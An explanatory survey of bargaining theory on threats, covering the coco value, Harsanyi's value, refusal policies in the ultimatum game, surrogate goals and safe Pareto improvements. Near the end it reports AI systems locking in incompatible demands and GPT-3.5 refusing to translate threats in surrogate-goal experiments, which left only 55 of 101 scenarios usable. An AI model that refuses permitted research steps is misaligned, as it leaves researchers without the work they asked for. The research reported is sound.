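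### Carrying out the threat while the talks continue

In Abreu and Pearce's model, disagreement delays a deal rather than ending negotiations. Two equally patient players play the same game round after round while they exchange offers. When one accepts the other's offer, they sign an enforceable contract that fixes efficient payoffs from then on. Until then, they receive the payoffs from their current actions.

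If both players are certain to be rational, this model predicts very little. By a folk theorem, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than their security level. Different expectations about how the talks will continue support different divisions.

Abreu and Pearce therefore add a small probability that each player is committed to a fixed way of bargaining. On each side, one possible committed type follows Nash's advice, demanding its payoff from the variable-threat game and playing its optimal threat until the other side gives in. Rational players imitate committed ones, and the talks become a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to concede.

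The burn game shows how the threat helps if payments between the players are possible. Suppose that Alice demands 6 and burns, while Bob demands 4 and defects. Until one of them gives in, Alice receives −1 and Bob −5 per unit of time. Bob could get 2 by accepting Alice's offer, so he loses 7 per unit of time by waiting for a chance of getting 4 instead. If r is the interest rate, he is willing to wait only if Alice concedes at a rate of r × 7/2 = 3.5r. Alice loses 5 per unit of time by waiting for a chance of getting 6 instead of 4, so Bob must concede at a rate of r × 5/2 = 2.5r.

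The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is that the player really is committed. A rational Alice would concede sooner than a rational Bob, so her reputation for commitment grows faster than his. But in equilibrium both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, so Bob must often concede at the very start, which makes his reputation jump when he doesn't. If each player initially appears committed with a probability of one in a thousand, Bob concedes immediately about 86% of the time. If that probability is one in a million, he does so about 98% of the time.

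Alice needs to burn. If she demanded 6 but only defected while she waited, her rate would be 0.5r and Bob's 1.5r, so she would be the one under pressure to concede at the start. She also cannot demand more. If she burned and demanded 7 while Bob defected and demanded 2, his rate of 7r would exceed her rate of 6r, and she would again be under pressure to concede.

As the probability of commitment approaches zero on both sides, the payoffs in every equilibrium approach those of the variable-threat game, which are (6,2) in this example. Abreu and Pearce prove that this still holds if some committed types change their demands over time or react to the other side's offers. A player gains essentially nothing by imitating these more complicated types instead of the simple Nash type. The result also does not require especially patient players.

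In this model, a rational Alice has a reason to carry out her threat, because she burns while Bob can still give in and expects his concession to make up for her loss. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, also returned to Nash's original game and developed a suggestion about equilibrium selection that he had not pursued. They applied similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they consider enforcing threats much less problematic than in Nash's static model.

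The players still need someone to enforce their agreement. Without binding contracts, Alice cannot guarantee Bob a particular share of the future, and many divisions are again possible even if both sides have reputations for commitment.

### When the other side cannot tell who is tough

Abreu and Pearce also assume that committed players announce at the start which type they are. So if Alice behaves like a tough negotiator, Bob knows that she is either tough or a rational player imitating one. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, drops this assumption and shows that the prediction can then fail.

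His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Nash's threat solution gives each player 1. If the only committed type always defects and never accepts less than 1, rational players each get 1 in every equilibrium.

Wolitzky then adds a soft type that also defects and demands 1, but eventually accepts any offer of at least 0. Among committed players, a fraction 1/K are tough and the rest are soft. Soft types concede at random times, chosen so that a committed player of unknown type concedes at a constant rate equal to the interest rate r.

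Suppose that Alice is rational and imitates the tough type, and that Bob believes she is committed. He can accept her offer of 1 now or hold out for 2. Concessions arrive at rate r and the future is discounted at rate r, so the chance of getting 2 later is worth exactly 1 today. Bob is therefore willing to wait until all the soft types have conceded, which takes (log K)/r. Alice then gets her 1, but discounted to the present it is worth only 1/K to her.

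Toughness is worth too little to protect Alice from a worse agreement. Rational players can settle on any efficient division that gives each of them more than 1/K. If K is 10, Alice's payoff can be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9.

Wolitzky proves a similar result for games with contracts in general. Starting from any set of beliefs about committed types, he adds further types while keeping the total probability of commitment the same. Under the new beliefs, almost every efficient and individually rational division is an equilibrium. There is a fixed limit on how much the probabilities of the original types need to fall, so those types don't have to become vanishingly rare.

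Abreu and Pearce's prediction therefore requires the Nash type to be possible on each side, but it also depends on how common tough types are relative to soft ones that look the same at first. If Bob thinks most people who burn give up soon afterwards, Alice's burning may encourage him to hold out.

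## What is the cooperative-competitive value, and why does it reward threats?

The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the outcome of Nash's variable-threat game when the players can pay each other. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai named it and gave a short formula for it, which splits any two-player game into a part where the players want the same thing and a part where their interests conflict. The formula shows how much a threat is worth and why a player who expects to receive the coco value has reason to look for new ways to hurt the other.

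### Splitting a game in two

Let A be the table of Alice's payoffs and B the table of Bob's. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, start from the identity

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first part is a team game, in which both players get the average of their two payoffs. The second part is a zero-sum game, in which each player gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's. A player's coco value is the largest payoff in the team game plus the player's minimax value in the zero-sum game, which is the amount the player can guarantee in that game.

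Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with a game in which only Alice has a choice. She can make a sacrifice, which gives her −1 and Bob 3, or decline, which gives both players 0.

| Alice's action | Payoffs | Team game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Sacrifice | (−1,3) | (1,1) | (−2,2) |

The best result in the team game is 1 each. In the zero-sum game, Alice does best by declining, which gives 0. The coco value is therefore (1,1), which the players reach when Alice makes the sacrifice and Bob pays her 2. They carry out only the action from the team game. The zero-sum game is hypothetical and affects only the payment. In the burn game, the best team result is 4 each and the zero-sum game is worth 2 to Alice, so Alice again gets 6 and Bob gets 2.

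The fallback in the contest need not be hostile. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100, splitting the customers if they choose the same place. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second $2. Their best plan is to send the first seller to the airport and the second to the beach, for a total of $240. In the contest both go to the beach, where the first would earn $50 and the second $100. The coco value is $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second, so the second pays the first $55. Without an agreement, both would go to the beach anyway, because it pays better whatever the other does. The formula treats this ordinary competition the same way as Alice's burning, which she would never do for its own sake.

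### Why the earlier solutions agree

Nash, Howard Raiffa (1953), and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal (1978) had each proposed a solution for games with threats. All three proposals let the players choose threats and then apply a bargaining solution to the resulting disagreement point. Nash used his own bargaining solution, Raiffa used the egalitarian solution, and Kalai and Rosenthal used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

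When the players can make side payments, all three proposals split the surplus equally, so the players choose their threats in the same zero-sum game under each. Reinhard Selten had also derived this value from axioms in 1960, for games described as a tree of successive moves.

The three proposals give different results in games without side payments. Kalai and Kalai expect that anyone who extends the coco value to these games will have to choose between incompatible axioms.

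### The axioms

The earlier proposals applied axioms only to the bargaining stage. Kalai and Kalai instead state five axioms about the game as a whole, and only the coco value satisfies all of them:

- Pareto optimality: the players' values add up to the largest available total.
- Payoff dominance: if one player's payoff is larger than the other's in every cell, so is that player's value. The longer paper requires only that it be at least as large.
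- Shift invariance: adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- Redundant strategies: adding an action that is equivalent to a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- Monotonicity in actions: giving a player an additional action never lowers that player's value.

The burn game shows how the result follows from the axioms. Suppose first that Alice could only burn, and that Bob had a button that would end the game with payoffs of (6,2). Burning gives (−1,−5), so Alice would be 4 ahead of Bob whether or not he pressed the button. By payoff dominance and shift invariance, her value must exceed his by at least 4. The largest total payoff is 8, so her value is at least 6.

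If Alice gets back her options to cooperate and defect, she still gets at least 6, by monotonicity. If Bob then loses his button, monotonicity implies that he can't gain from losing it, and the largest total is still 8, so Alice again gets at least 6. The same argument with Bob limited to defecting shows that he gets at least 2. Since the two values add up to 8, they must be 6 and 2. The axiom about redundant strategies covers games in which the best threat is a mixture of actions.

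### Private information

Kalai and Kalai extend the value to players who know different things. The team part assumes the players share all their information honestly, while the contest part assumes each player uses only their own. A sixth axiom requires that a player never gains from having less information.

Suppose sunshine and cloud are equally likely, and the beach has 200 customers in sunshine and none under cloud. The coco values, in dollars, depend on who knows the weather in advance.

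| | Second seller does not know | Second seller knows |
|---|---|---|
| First seller does not know | (95,145) | (85,175) |
| First seller knows | (115,145) | (100,160) |

If the first seller already knows the weather, telling the second seller adds nothing to the total of 260. But it moves 15 from the first seller to the second, because the second can now compete more effectively in the hypothetical contest. Information can therefore earn its owner money in the same way a threat does.

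The players also need a reason to reveal what they know. Partners who split their total profit equally both want that profit to be as large as possible, so neither gains by lying. A side payment fixed in advance can compensate the stronger partner without changing this incentive. If the players agree before receiving their information, they only need everyone to be able to observe the actual payoffs later. If they already have their information, everyone must also be able to find out what other choices would have earned. In this second case, each player submits a fallback action in a sealed envelope, and the side payment depends on what those actions would have earned.

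The weather and market prices satisfy this condition, but a worker's hidden effort or a collector's enjoyment of a painting does not. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no procedure ensures that a buyer and a seller with private valuations make every worthwhile trade. Even when the condition holds, the players can refuse arbitration and play an ordinary equilibrium of the original game.

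### More than two players

The team game extends easily to more players, but the minimax value is defined only for two. In 1963, John Harsanyi avoided this limitation by considering every way of dividing the players into two opposing coalitions. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, call the result of such a contest the threat power of a coalition S, written δ(S). It is the largest value that the members of S, acting together, can guarantee for their total payoff minus the total payoff of everyone else.

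Harsanyi then used the Shapley value, which averages each player's contribution over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. Kohlberg and Neyman reduce the result to a simple formula. In a game with n players, for each size k from 1 to n, they average δ(S) over all coalitions of k players that include player i. Player i's value is the average of these n numbers. For two players, this is the coco value. In the burn game, Alice alone has a threat power of 4 and both players together have 8, so she gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6.

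In one of their examples with three players, Alice and Bob each choose between two options. All three players get 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Carol has no choice to make. Alice's threat power is −2/3 alone, 2/3 with Carol, 2 with Bob and 6 with both. Her value is therefore

(−2/3 + (2/3 + 2)/2 + 6)/3 = 20/9,

or about 2.22. Bob gets the same, and Carol gets about 1.56. Although Carol can do nothing, she has something to lose, so she pays each of the others 2/9 not to choose differently.

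Harsanyi's construction corrected an older one by John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Lloyd Shapley, who assigned each coalition its security level. Their method lets a player use one action to protect herself and another to hurt her opponent. In the burn game, Alice can guarantee herself 1 by defecting and hold Bob to −5 by burning, so the older method would give her 7 and Bob 1. In Harsanyi's contest, she must choose a single strategy for both purposes, so her own loss from burning counts against her.

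In an example from Kalai and Kalai, Alice can either give both players 2 or reduce Bob's payoff to 0 while her own falls below zero. Punishing Bob would therefore lower her payoff more than his. The older method still gives her 3 and Bob 1, however large her loss would be, while the coco value gives them 2 each. The coco value doesn't reward a threat like this one, but it does reward a threat that would hurt the victim more than the threatener.

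The threat powers don't fit Shapley's original theory, which assigns zero to the coalition with no members. Here that coalition's threat power is minus the largest total, because all the players are on the other side. Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of threats*, solved this by proving that versions of Shapley's axioms still determine a unique value. In their 2021 paper, they state axioms for the strategic game itself. The value must distribute the largest total, treat interchangeable players alike, give nothing to a player who neither receives nor affects any payoff, and be additive across two unrelated games. The fifth axiom, balanced threats, requires that everyone's value be zero if every coalition's threat power is zero. Only Harsanyi's value satisfies all five. Kohlberg and Neyman leave out payoff dominance because they consider it unreasonable for more than two players.

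Others have extended the theory. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) defines values for players in partial coalitions as well as in the full group. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) proves a similar uniqueness theorem for stochastic games, in which play moves between states.

### What a new way of hurting someone earns

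Suppose Alice acquires an option that costs her nothing and that Bob would pay 1,000 to avoid. If she previously had no influence over him, her lead in the contest rises from 0 to 1,000. She receives half of this, so Bob pays her 500 not to use the option. Diffractor uses this case in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* to argue that a rule based on the coco value encourages people to invent increasingly nasty harms solely to improve their bargaining position, with no intention of carrying them out.

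The burn game shows that the effect has no upper limit. Suppose burning leaves Bob with −105 instead of −5, and still leaves Alice with −1. Her guaranteed lead rises from 4 to 104, so she gets (8 + 104)/2 = 56 and Bob gets (8 − 104)/2 = −48. They still cooperate and produce 8, but Bob pays Alice 52 and ends up worse off than in any outcome of the game without burning. The result is still technically individually rational for him, because his security level is now −105.

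Alice would therefore be willing to spend up to 50 to make the harm 100 units worse, although she and Bob have only 8 to share. Bob would be willing to spend just as much on protection. If each acquired an equally harmful weapon, the threats would cancel out and both would have wasted their money. Pareto optimality doesn't rule out this waste, because it applies only to the game the players face after acquiring their weapons.

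Kohlberg and Neyman's discussion paper *Cooperative Strategic Games* explicitly includes a player's ability to inflict losses on others in the worth of that player's position. One of their applications is bribery, where an official can withhold a permit without losing anything. Their 2021 paper gives the following values for the official's position, which measure the potential gain from bribes.

| The official's power | Official's share |
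|---|---|
| Approve or reject each project separately | half of the total value of the projects |
| Approve one of ten equally valuable projects | 10/11 of the value of one project |
| Approve all projects or none, with many applicants | about a quarter of the total value |

The official earns most of the value of a single permit because the applicants compete for it. The power to reject all projects or none is worth less than the power to reject them one by one, because an official who sides with some applicants against the rest would also hurt those allies by rejecting everything.

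Kohlberg and Neyman suggest that such figures could help in designing penalties to deter bribery. Using the value to estimate how much an official could extort does not imply that the official deserves the money. Diffractor objects to adopting the value as a rule for dividing gains, which would give people a reason to seek this kind of power.

### Can an extra option make someone worse off?

Diffractor concludes that the axiom to give up is monotonicity in actions, and uses the game of Chicken as a counterexample. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If Alice's car never had a steering wheel, she can only go straight, so a sensible Bob swerves and she gets 5. If she can steer, Bob has grounds to demand that she swerve some of the time,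 and a fair agreement gives each of them 3, so the extra option makes her worse off.

The coco value avoids this result by giving Alice only 3 even when she cannot steer. In the hypothetical contest, Bob threatens to drive straight into her, which would leave him 11 worse off than swerving. Alice therefore pays him 2 to swerve, even though swerving is already his best response to a car that can only go straight.

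The questionable step in the burn game is giving Alice back her other options. If she could only burn, Bob would gladly press a button that gave her 6 and him 2, but it doesn't follow that he should accept the same terms when she could cooperate instead. As Diffractor explains, someone might pay a person whom chance had locked into a harmful action and still refuse to pay a person who had other options.

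Kohlberg and Neyman derive monotonicity from their formula rather than assuming it, so anyone who rejects monotonicity must also reject at least one of their five axioms.

Diffractor tentatively proposes requiring the fallback to be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by departing from the recommendation. In the burn game, the only such fallback is mutual defection, so the players get 4 each. But Chicken has many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. With more than two players, it is also unclear how the players outside a coalition should behave. Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value as a replacement for the coco value.

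### Reasons to keep the axiom

Kalai and Kalai defend monotonicity with an example about two neighbours who share a lawn. If only one waters it, the one who waters gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither or both water it, they get nothing. The coco value is (3,3), so one neighbour waters the lawn and the other pays 2. Suppose Bob's sprinkler breaks. Watering is still worth 1 to Alice, so Bob could refuse to pay, expect her to water anyway, and get 5. If an arbitrator accepted this, the neighbour who couldn't help would get more than the one who could, and each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Kalai and Kalai also argue more generally that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing what they can do.

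Bob's refusal is a kind of commitment. Alice could also commit, by leaving her gardener an irrevocable order to water the lawn only if Bob pays 4, which would give her 5 and Bob 1. Kalai and Kalai see the equal division as a balance between these conflicting commitments.

A commenter on Diffractor's post makes a related point using updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the best policy in advance instead of the best action once a situation has arisen. A driver with a steering wheel can still adopt the policy of going straight if the talks fail. If this policy gets her a better agreement, she has a reason to adopt it, so the coco value's assumption that she would carry it out is not absurd.

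In the burn game, a rule that gave Alice 6 if burning were her only option, and 4 otherwise, would reward her for building the machine that burns automatically. To avoid this, the rule would have to distinguish an Alice who locked herself into burning from one who was locked in by chance, but the payoff table is the same in both cases.

Kalai and Kalai acknowledge a similar difficulty with the lawn. If Alice owns the lawn and Bob only enjoys looking at it, the payoffs are the same as when they share it and his sprinkler is broken. But they say it may seem unfair for her to demand payment for watering her own lawn, and the division (1,5) may be more reasonable. The choice between (3,3) and (1,5) then depends on who owns the lawn, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

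## How can an agent avoid rewarding threats?

One way to tell a threat from an ordinary fallback is to ask whether the other side would still take the action if doing so could not affect the bargain. In the burn game, Alice would not burn, since defecting gives her a higher payoff after a breakdown. Her only reason to announce the burn is the payment it might bring. By this test, the two hot-dog sellers in the previous section are not threatening each other, because each would go to the beach anyway.

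The same question applies to everyday cases. Commenters on Samin (2024), *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, warn that someone who ignored every "threat" would soon lose their house, because lenders do repossess the homes of people who stop paying. Samin agrees that this is not a threat, since repossession is in the lender's own interest. But he makes an exception when people have given themselves such an interest in order to extract concessions. If Alice builds a machine that burns automatically when the talks fail, the question is whether she would have built it if it could not affect the bargain.

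The test concerns only motives, so Alice passes if she simply enjoys Bob's losses, because she would burn anyway. Whether she has any right to do so is a separate moral question.

### An equilibrium as the fallback

We can turn the test into a rule by requiring the fallback to be a Nash equilibrium of the game without an agreement. Each side's fallback action is then its best reply to the other's, so neither side has picked an action just to influence the talks. In the burn game, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the disagreement point is (1,1) and each player gets 4, as if Alice could not burn. Making the burn more harmful doesn't change this outcome, whereas under the coco value Bob's payment grows with the harm.

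The rule leaves some advantages in place. The hot-dog sellers still get their coco values, because going to the beach is both their equilibrium and their optimal threat. The second seller therefore still benefits from being the stronger competitor.

Diffractor, who proposed a version of this rule, also defends it by considering what happens when talks fail. A player whose fallback is a best reply would not regret choosing it. Alice, who threatened to burn, would wish she had chosen a different fallback.

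However, the rule gives Alice a reason to change her own preferences before the talks begin. Suppose she acquires a taste for burning, so that it gives her 2 instead of −1. Burning is now her best reply to defection, and the only equilibrium payoffs are (2,−5). The surplus is 11, so Alice gets 7.5 and Bob gets 0.5. Alice's payoff is higher than the 6 she could have got by threatening to burn with her old preferences. One could exclude this by asking why she acquired the taste, but the payoff table doesn't include that information.

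Another possibility is to set the disagreement point to what would actually happen if talks broke down. But nobody observes this if the parties agree, so the only evidence comes from similar talks that failed.

### Why security levels are worse

In the burn game, using maximin payoffs as the fallback gives Alice even more than she gets in the variable-threat game, although this fallback may seem more neutral because it is what each party can secure without anyone's help. The maximin payoffs are (1,−5), which lead to the same (7,1) division as the older method that Harsanyi corrected.

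With security levels, Alice's own loss from burning no longer counts against her, so they reward her for any harm she is able to do, including harm she would never find worth threatening.

### Too many equilibria

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, which players reach by following a shared random signal, to Nash equilibria. One reason is that the possible fallback payoffs then form a convex set, because a mixture of two correlated equilibria is always a correlated equilibrium, while a mixture of two Nash equilibria may not be a Nash equilibrium. Algorithms can also find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, while Nash equilibria are computationally hard to find. The shared signal is a small extra assumption, because parties who can agree on a joint strategy could presumably also coordinate after the talks fail.

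Convexity does not help to choose among these equilibria. In Chicken, Alice and Bob could follow a signal under which Alice always swerves and Bob goes straight, which gives (1,5). They could also follow one that reverses these roles, or one that uses a coin toss to decide who swerves. All of these equilibria reach the largest possible total of 6, so there is no surplus to divide and the fallback is the final outcome. Alice can get anything from 1 to 5, depending on which equilibrium the rule uses, and this choice is what she and Bob were bargaining over.

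With three or more parties, a coalition's fallback also depends on whether the players outside it act together. Suppose Alice can buy from Bob or Carol. The sellers can charge her a monopoly price if they act as one player, but if they act separately, they undercut each other and she pays very little. Her fallback is better in the second case, and the theory does not determine which case to use.

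### Could it be rational to commit to the harsher fallback?

An equilibrium fallback assumes that Alice will do what is best for her once the talks have failed. The argument for choosing a policy in advance, which the previous section applied to Chicken, also counts against this assumption. Alice has a reason to adopt a policy of burning after a breakdown, because it gets her 6 instead of 4.

The reply is that Bob can also choose a policy. Suppose he decides in advance whether he will pay people who threaten him.

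| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to burn | (6,2) | (−1,−5) |
| Alice makes no threat | (4,4) | (4,4) |

If Bob pays with probability p, Alice's expected payoff from the threat is 6p − (1 − p). This exceeds 4, her payoff without the threat, only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If Alice knows that Bob always refuses, she does better by not threatening him, and he gets 4 instead of 2.

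This reply assumes that Alice looks at Bob's policy before she chooses her own. If she commits to burning whenever he refuses, whatever his policy is, he does best by paying. Suppose that a fraction f of the people Bob meets commit blindly in this way, while the rest threaten him only if he would pay. He gets 4(1 − f) − 5f = 4 − 9f on average if his policy is to refuse, and always 2 if it is to pay. Refusing is therefore better only if f is below 2/9, or about 22%.

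One critic in the discussion of Samin's post calls the problem symmetric because the threatener and the target each want a policy that ignores the other's policy, so that the other has to adapt. Potential targets might have an advantage because they can cooperate with one another, but the critic thinks other factors could favour threateners.

Samin argues that a sensible agent swerves to avoid a real boulder, but not to avoid someone who has made herself behave like a boulder because she expects others to swerve. Another commenter objects that this gives people an incentive to pass for part of nature. Samin replies that an agent can avoid any way of deciding that would encourage this. His answer relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which agents take into account how others respond to their way of making decisions. According to the same discussion, nobody has yet formalised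 such a theory well enough to derive these results.

Agents can also make incompatible commitments by accident. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

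### Accepting unfair offers with reduced probability

Bob can also mix the two policies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for doing this, which Samin explains using the ultimatum game. Alice proposes how to divide 100, and Bob either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If Bob accepts every offer, Alice has no reason to offer him more than a token amount. If he rejects every unfair offer, even a small disagreement about what is fair means neither gets anything.

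Under Yudkowsky's rule, Bob always accepts fair offers and rejects unfair ones just often enough that Alice gains nothing by making them. Suppose an even split is fair and Alice proposes to keep 60 of 100. Bob accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or 5/6, so Alice expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, the amount she would get for certain by proposing an even split. In general, if her fair share is F and she tries to keep a larger amount k, he accepts with a probability just under F/k. The table shows the limiting values.

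| Alice tries to keep | Bob accepts | Alice expects | Bob expects | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

Bob goes slightly further below the limit as Alice asks for more, so that her expected payoff keeps falling. In a passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky insists that Bob is not retaliating harder against worse offers. Alice may have made an honest mistake, so Bob should not try to wipe out everything she hoped to gain.

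Other rules also deter unfair offers, but they waste more. One commenter suggests accepting an offer with a probability equal to the fraction offered. Alice's expected payoff is again highest if she offers half, but Bob would accept an offer of 40 only 40% of the time instead of 83%, and he would reject half of all even splits.

The same reasoning applies to the burn game if the fair outcome is 4 each. When Alice demands 6 and threatens to burn, Bob can give in with a probability just under 5/7, the point at which her threat stops being profitable. His expected payoff is then about 0, because he gets 2 if he gives in and −5 if he does not, so he would have done better to give in for certain. The rule therefore benefits him only by preventing threats, which requires Alice to know about it and believe it. Bob also needs to know her payoffs to calculate the probability. Samin advises someone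 who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all.

If Alice can make repeated offers and Bob applies the rule separately to each, she can start with a very greedy one and improve it slightly after each rejection. If he instead refuses any unfair offer after the first, she can propose to keep 90, which he accepts about 56% of the time, and propose an even split if he refuses. On average, she then gets about 72 and he gets about 28. Samin suggests that Bob should reject all the early offers, make counteroffers, and randomise only once Alice has made her final offer. But Alice may have a good reason to make a better offer, such as finding that her alternative is worse than she expected. Bob often cannot tell whether she has such a reason or is using a tactic, and the commenters do not find a strategy that allows honest second offers without being exploitable.

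### Is the rejection itself a threat?

Rejecting 40 leaves Bob with nothing, and he would do it only if it could affect the offers he receives. His policy is therefore a threat by the counterfactual test. A comment in *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* accepts this conclusion and adds that threats can be good.

The comment also points out that the same formula can support a greedy demand. If Bob claimed that 80 was his fair share, he would accept an even split with a probability just under 20/50, or 40%. If Alice took his policy as given, she would do best to offer him 80, but she could instead respond with her own policy of rarely offering 80. The rule protects whatever division Bob starts from, so the choice of that division needs a separate justification. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his original post, where he assumed a "magical" solution that supplies the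 fair outcome.

### When ideas of fairness differ

Suppose that Alice and Bob are splitting 100, and each sincerely believes that they deserve 60. Alice offers Bob 40, keeping 60 for herself. Bob thinks that her fair share is 40, so he accepts with a probability just under 40/60, or two thirds. Alice's expected gain is then about 40 and Bob's is about 26.7. On average they lose about a third of the possible gain, but they would have got nothing if both had insisted on 60.

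The original version of the idea, in Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in a fair one. It does not involve randomising. In the paper's example, two agents who can read each other's source code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 12 in total if they always cooperate and 8 if they always defect. If one of them always cooperates and the other defects once, they get 9 and 14. Suppose Alice considers (12,12) fair and Bob considers (11,13) fair. If Alice accepted (11,13), others would have a reason to distort their ideas of fairness. She can safely accept (10,11), because Bob gets less than the 12 he would get under her idea of a fair deal.

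In practice, each agent could prepare a list of increasingly unfair outcomes, such as (100,100), (98,99) and (96,98), with each step worse for the other side. The agents may reach an outcome on both lists before either falls back on mutual defection. They must also account for the other side's outside opportunities. If a buyer can make the same unfair purchase again next door, the buyer loses nothing by buying less from each seller. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

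A commenter named Stuart proposed that each side receive what the other considers its fair share. In the example, Alice would get the 11 that Bob thinks she deserves, and Bob would get the 12 that she thinks he deserves. Both do better than at (10,11). But neither side's payoff depends on how much it allows the other, so Alice could lower Bob's share without reducing her own, whether out of slight malice or to put pressure on him. Under Yudkowsky's version, a small penalty for each step away from fairness gives her a reason not to.

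### Surrogate goals

Under all these rules, a threatener who misjudges the target, commits too early or has a different idea of fairness may still carry out a threat. Surrogate goals are meant to reduce the harm when this happens. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

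Suppose Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Before any threat arrived, Bob could have given his agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. If the agent cares about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertisements, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

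In the burn game, Bob's representative could pick some harmless act that would lower Alice's payoff as much as burning, and treat it as if it reduced Bob's payoff to −5. The representative would still transfer 2 to Alice, so an agreement would still give (6,2). Suppose that the talks fail 10% of the time and that the harmless act leaves Bob with 1, as after mutual defection. His expected payoff rises from 1.3 to 1.9, while Alice's stays at 5.3. Surrogate goals therefore do not make threats unprofitable, since Bob gives Alice as much as before. His improvement comes entirely from the cases where she carries out her threat.

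Alice loses nothing under this arrangement, so she has no reason to resist it, as she would if Bob committed himself never to give in. Bob also does not have to estimate how likely she is to threaten him, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. However, for the arrangement to work, she must believe that his agent really cares equally about both outcomes. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that if the agent responds identically to both threats, Alice is indifferent between them and may still choose the harmful one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat, but he would then be worse off if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal.

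### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals, using agents based on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each scenario included an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They aimed to make a model give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

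Explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) came closest to the target, and a three-step procedure came almost as close. The procedure uses separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The last prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

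The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where the models could prevent money from burning and nobody had made a threat, it changed their choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. The task becomes harder if the target can also retaliate, or if carrying out the threat would affect a third party, because it is then less clear which response to the surrogate threat corresponds to which response to the original. The experiments covered only the target's side and did not test whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

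### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties interact so that everyone does at least as well as they otherwise would have, however they would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two sides that would go to war over a territory. The two sides could instead tell their representatives to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

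An ordinary compromise does not offer the same guarantee. In Chicken, each driver may expect to go straight while the other swerves. Each then expects a payoff of 5, but their combined payoff can be at most 6, so no agreement looks better to both. They also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how the players can improve a version of Chicken without settling this disagreement. Bob has a third option, to concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0. He would always rather swerve, so both expect him never to concede. Before playing, they agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and that they will reveal the papers at the same time. They also commit to a joint action and payment for each pair of words.

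| Words | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs after the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | (−9,−9) | (−2,−2) |
| Only Alice "dare" | (5,1) | (5,3) |
| Only Bob "dare" | (1,5) | (3,5) |
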